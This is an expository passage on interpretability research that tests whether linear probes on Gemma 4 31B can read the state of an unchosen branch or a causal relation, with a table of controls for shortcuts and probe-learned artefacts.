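Sion gave Gemma 4 31B a small graph with two possible first moves and asked it to pick the better one. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify a state two steps along the branch the model had not chosen. The original target was that branch's final state, but in all 300 pilot graphs this state had the lowest reward printed in the prompt, so a program that only looked for the smallest number would have identified it.

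With the new target, the probe had to be right on both graphs in a related pair, which guessing would achieve about 2.8 per cent of the time. The probe succeeded on 2.0 per cent of 293 pairs, while a baseline that used a few features of the text and the model's choice succeeded on 19.5 per cent. Further analysis showed that a decoder could take another shortcut by recognising the state on the chosen branch and finding the other state by elimination.

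Sion then built pairs in which the model's choice, the candidate answers and their internal representations stayed the same, while the correct answer switched. A decoder that used only the unchanged information would give the same answer both times and be right at most half the time. The probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, which did not differ significantly from chance. Sion treats this as a limit of this test, not as proof that the model represents only the option it chooses.

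The same distinctions suggest three controls for a probe that seems to read causes:

| Possible source | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The state encodes the relation | Change which event causes which, keeping the names, the question and the model's answer the same | The probe's reading changes with the relation |
| The model computes the relation when asked | Read the state before and after the question, and vary how many causal steps the answer requires | The probe works only after the question, and later in the model when there are more steps |
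| The probe learned the relation | Train the same kind of probe on the prompt's words or on a network with random weights | This probe does as well as the original |

The second control matters because models in the box experiments often worked out where an object was only when asked. Causal relations could work the same way, in which case nothing in the model's state after the story would mark one event as the cause. The control's results need careful interpretation, since a harder question may also be longer or use rarer words, and Sion warns against treating the order of layers as the course of a thought over time.

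If the probe learned the causal relation itself, the model may have answered wrongly simply because it never computed the cause. The researchers would then be comparing the model's answer with a calculation that only the probe had made.
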